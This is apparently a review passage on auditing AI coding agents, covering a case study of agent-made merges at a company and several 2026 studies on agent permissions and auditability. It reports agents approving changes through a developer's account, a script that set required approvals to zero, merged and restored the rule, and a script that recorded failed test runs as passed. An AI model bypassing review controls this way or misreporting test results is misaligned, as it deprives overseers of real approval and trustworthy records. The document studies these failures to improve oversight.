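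The company required every change to the main code to pass the tests and be approved from an account other than the author's before it was merged. GitHub enforced this rule without interruption from 3 October 2026, and all 263 merges in the next two weeks, excluding automatic updates of outside packages, satisfied it. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these, markers showed that an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub's records show one person approving another's work, even though agents may have done both.

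Manji decided some of the 71 merges and left the others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which, and nobody can reconstruct it now. The enforced check worked as the team had configured it, but it couldn't show whether a second person had accepted a change, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

GitHub also can't record a condition attached to an approval. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

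Before October, the agents had also used Manji's account to switch the rule off. One script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Another script misread the test results and recorded four merges as having passed. A test run had failed for three of them, and none had started before the fourth merge. Manji found such merges by checking GitHub's own records to see whether the approval and the test result for the exact version merged came before the merge. In the five days before continuous enforcement began, 41 of 59 merges met both conditions. The check needs about a thousand automated requests for 786 changes, so a team could run it regularly.

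Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the protection settings. Bashi AI hadn't yet made these changes when the study ended. The evidence comes from one repository and a team of three. Manji directed the agents, and Claude helped analyze the data and write the paper. The transcripts cover only Manji's computer. The project began in July, but the transcripts begin in mid-September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. A team that expects an audit therefore has to copy its transcripts elsewhere.

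### Permissions that nobody wrote down

An audit also needs a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found 6,145 agent configuration files in 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Only 31 (0.5%) declared the agent's permissions, compared with 33% of the configuration files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

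Madatha calls this result indicative because the software that searched for declarations was unreliable. Teams may also set limits outside the repository, such as in personal settings or account permissions. But an auditor who has only the repository will rarely find a limit to compare with the agent's actions. Even when an agent's configuration file declares permissions, several harnesses, including Codex and OpenCode, do little or nothing to enforce them, according to Madatha.

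### Comparisons with and without constraints

Nobody appears to have given the same tasks to constrained and unconstrained coding agents, then compared how accurately and quickly auditors could answer the same questions from each set of records. Such a test would help measure whether constraints make work easier to audit. The three closest comparisons are small, and each leaves out an important part of the test.

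*R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) compared a constrained agent with an unconstrained one on scientific work. The main test was a single workflow of five actions, such as loading medical data and training a simple classifier, with 5 to 10 runs per experiment. The constrained agent had to describe each action in a fixed format, and software then checked, carried out and logged it. The log contained all five actions, compared with none for the unconstrained agent. The two agents' classifiers were equally accurate.

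The result is almost entirely due to the experiment's design, because Sureshkumar gave the unconstrained agent no logging. Codex and Claude Code already keep transcripts, so adding constraints to them would make a much smaller difference. The experiment does show that a harness can log every action without making the agent's work worse, at least on one easy task. Dhage points out that the test was small and didn't separate the effects of individual constraints. Dhage's comparison was much larger, but it measured whether runs were repeatable, not whether an auditor could understand them.

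In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) studied a large software company's architecture documents, which describe a system's structure and the reasons for it. Their agent had to use names from a shared catalog, mark gaps instead of filling them with plausible text, and list at least one rejected alternative for each decision. One measure was traceability, or how well a document explained its decisions and linked them to requirements. The average score was 44% for 19 documents that people wrote before the company adopted the new tools, and 79% for 13 that the agent wrote. Across 13 pairs, each made up of a human-written document and the agent's rewrite of it, the median rose from 53% to 80%.

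This comparison is between a constrained agent and people, so it can't show what the constraints added. The agent also had better templates and more background material than the original authors. A single model from the same family as the agent scored every document once, and the scoring wasn't blind to authorship. Seven of the agent's 13 documents contained no references to the company's issue tracker because the agent had no access to it, and stricter rules wouldn't have supplied those references.

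Klatt and colleagues also asked 13 practitioners to produce a document with the agent, then interviewed them. All said first drafts were faster, often taking minutes instead of days or weeks. But checking took longer, and one estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft would take at least a day. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component. The researchers didn't measure review time over a whole project. The interviews suggest that even a well-organized document can take a long time to check, because the reviewer has to find out whether it is true.

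The third comparison comes from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that turns the plan for a medical study into an analysis of hospital records. Written contracts carry accepted decisions from one stage to the next, such as which database to use or when a patient's treatment began. Five analysts who had used the harness gave its auditability a median rating of 5 out of 5. Their median estimate of the active work in a typical study was 40 hours without the harness and 28 hours with it.

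Five analysts estimated these savings for an imagined study, assuming that doctors would answer every question immediately. Their estimates varied widely, with a median saving of 25 hours per person and an interval from 6 to 60. They compared the harness with their usual way of working, not with a less constrained agent, and they didn't rate the auditability of the alternative. The paper also reports controlled experiments with hundreds of runs, but these measured whether the results were correct, not how long a person needed to check them.

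Better records could still help the people who review code. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) reports that when an agent wrote the change, it is harder for reviewers to establish several things they need to know, including what testing the agent did, whether the description matches the code, and which parts came from AI. Reviewers could find some of this in a trace of the agent's work, but they would also have more to read. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) tested this on 339 pieces of agent-written code, with other agents as the reviewers. The traces were a useful addition to the code, but finding more of the known problems could take more tokens and a longer review. Simpler versions of the trace were competitive with more elaborate ones, so a team may not need to show reviewers everything it stores for an audit.
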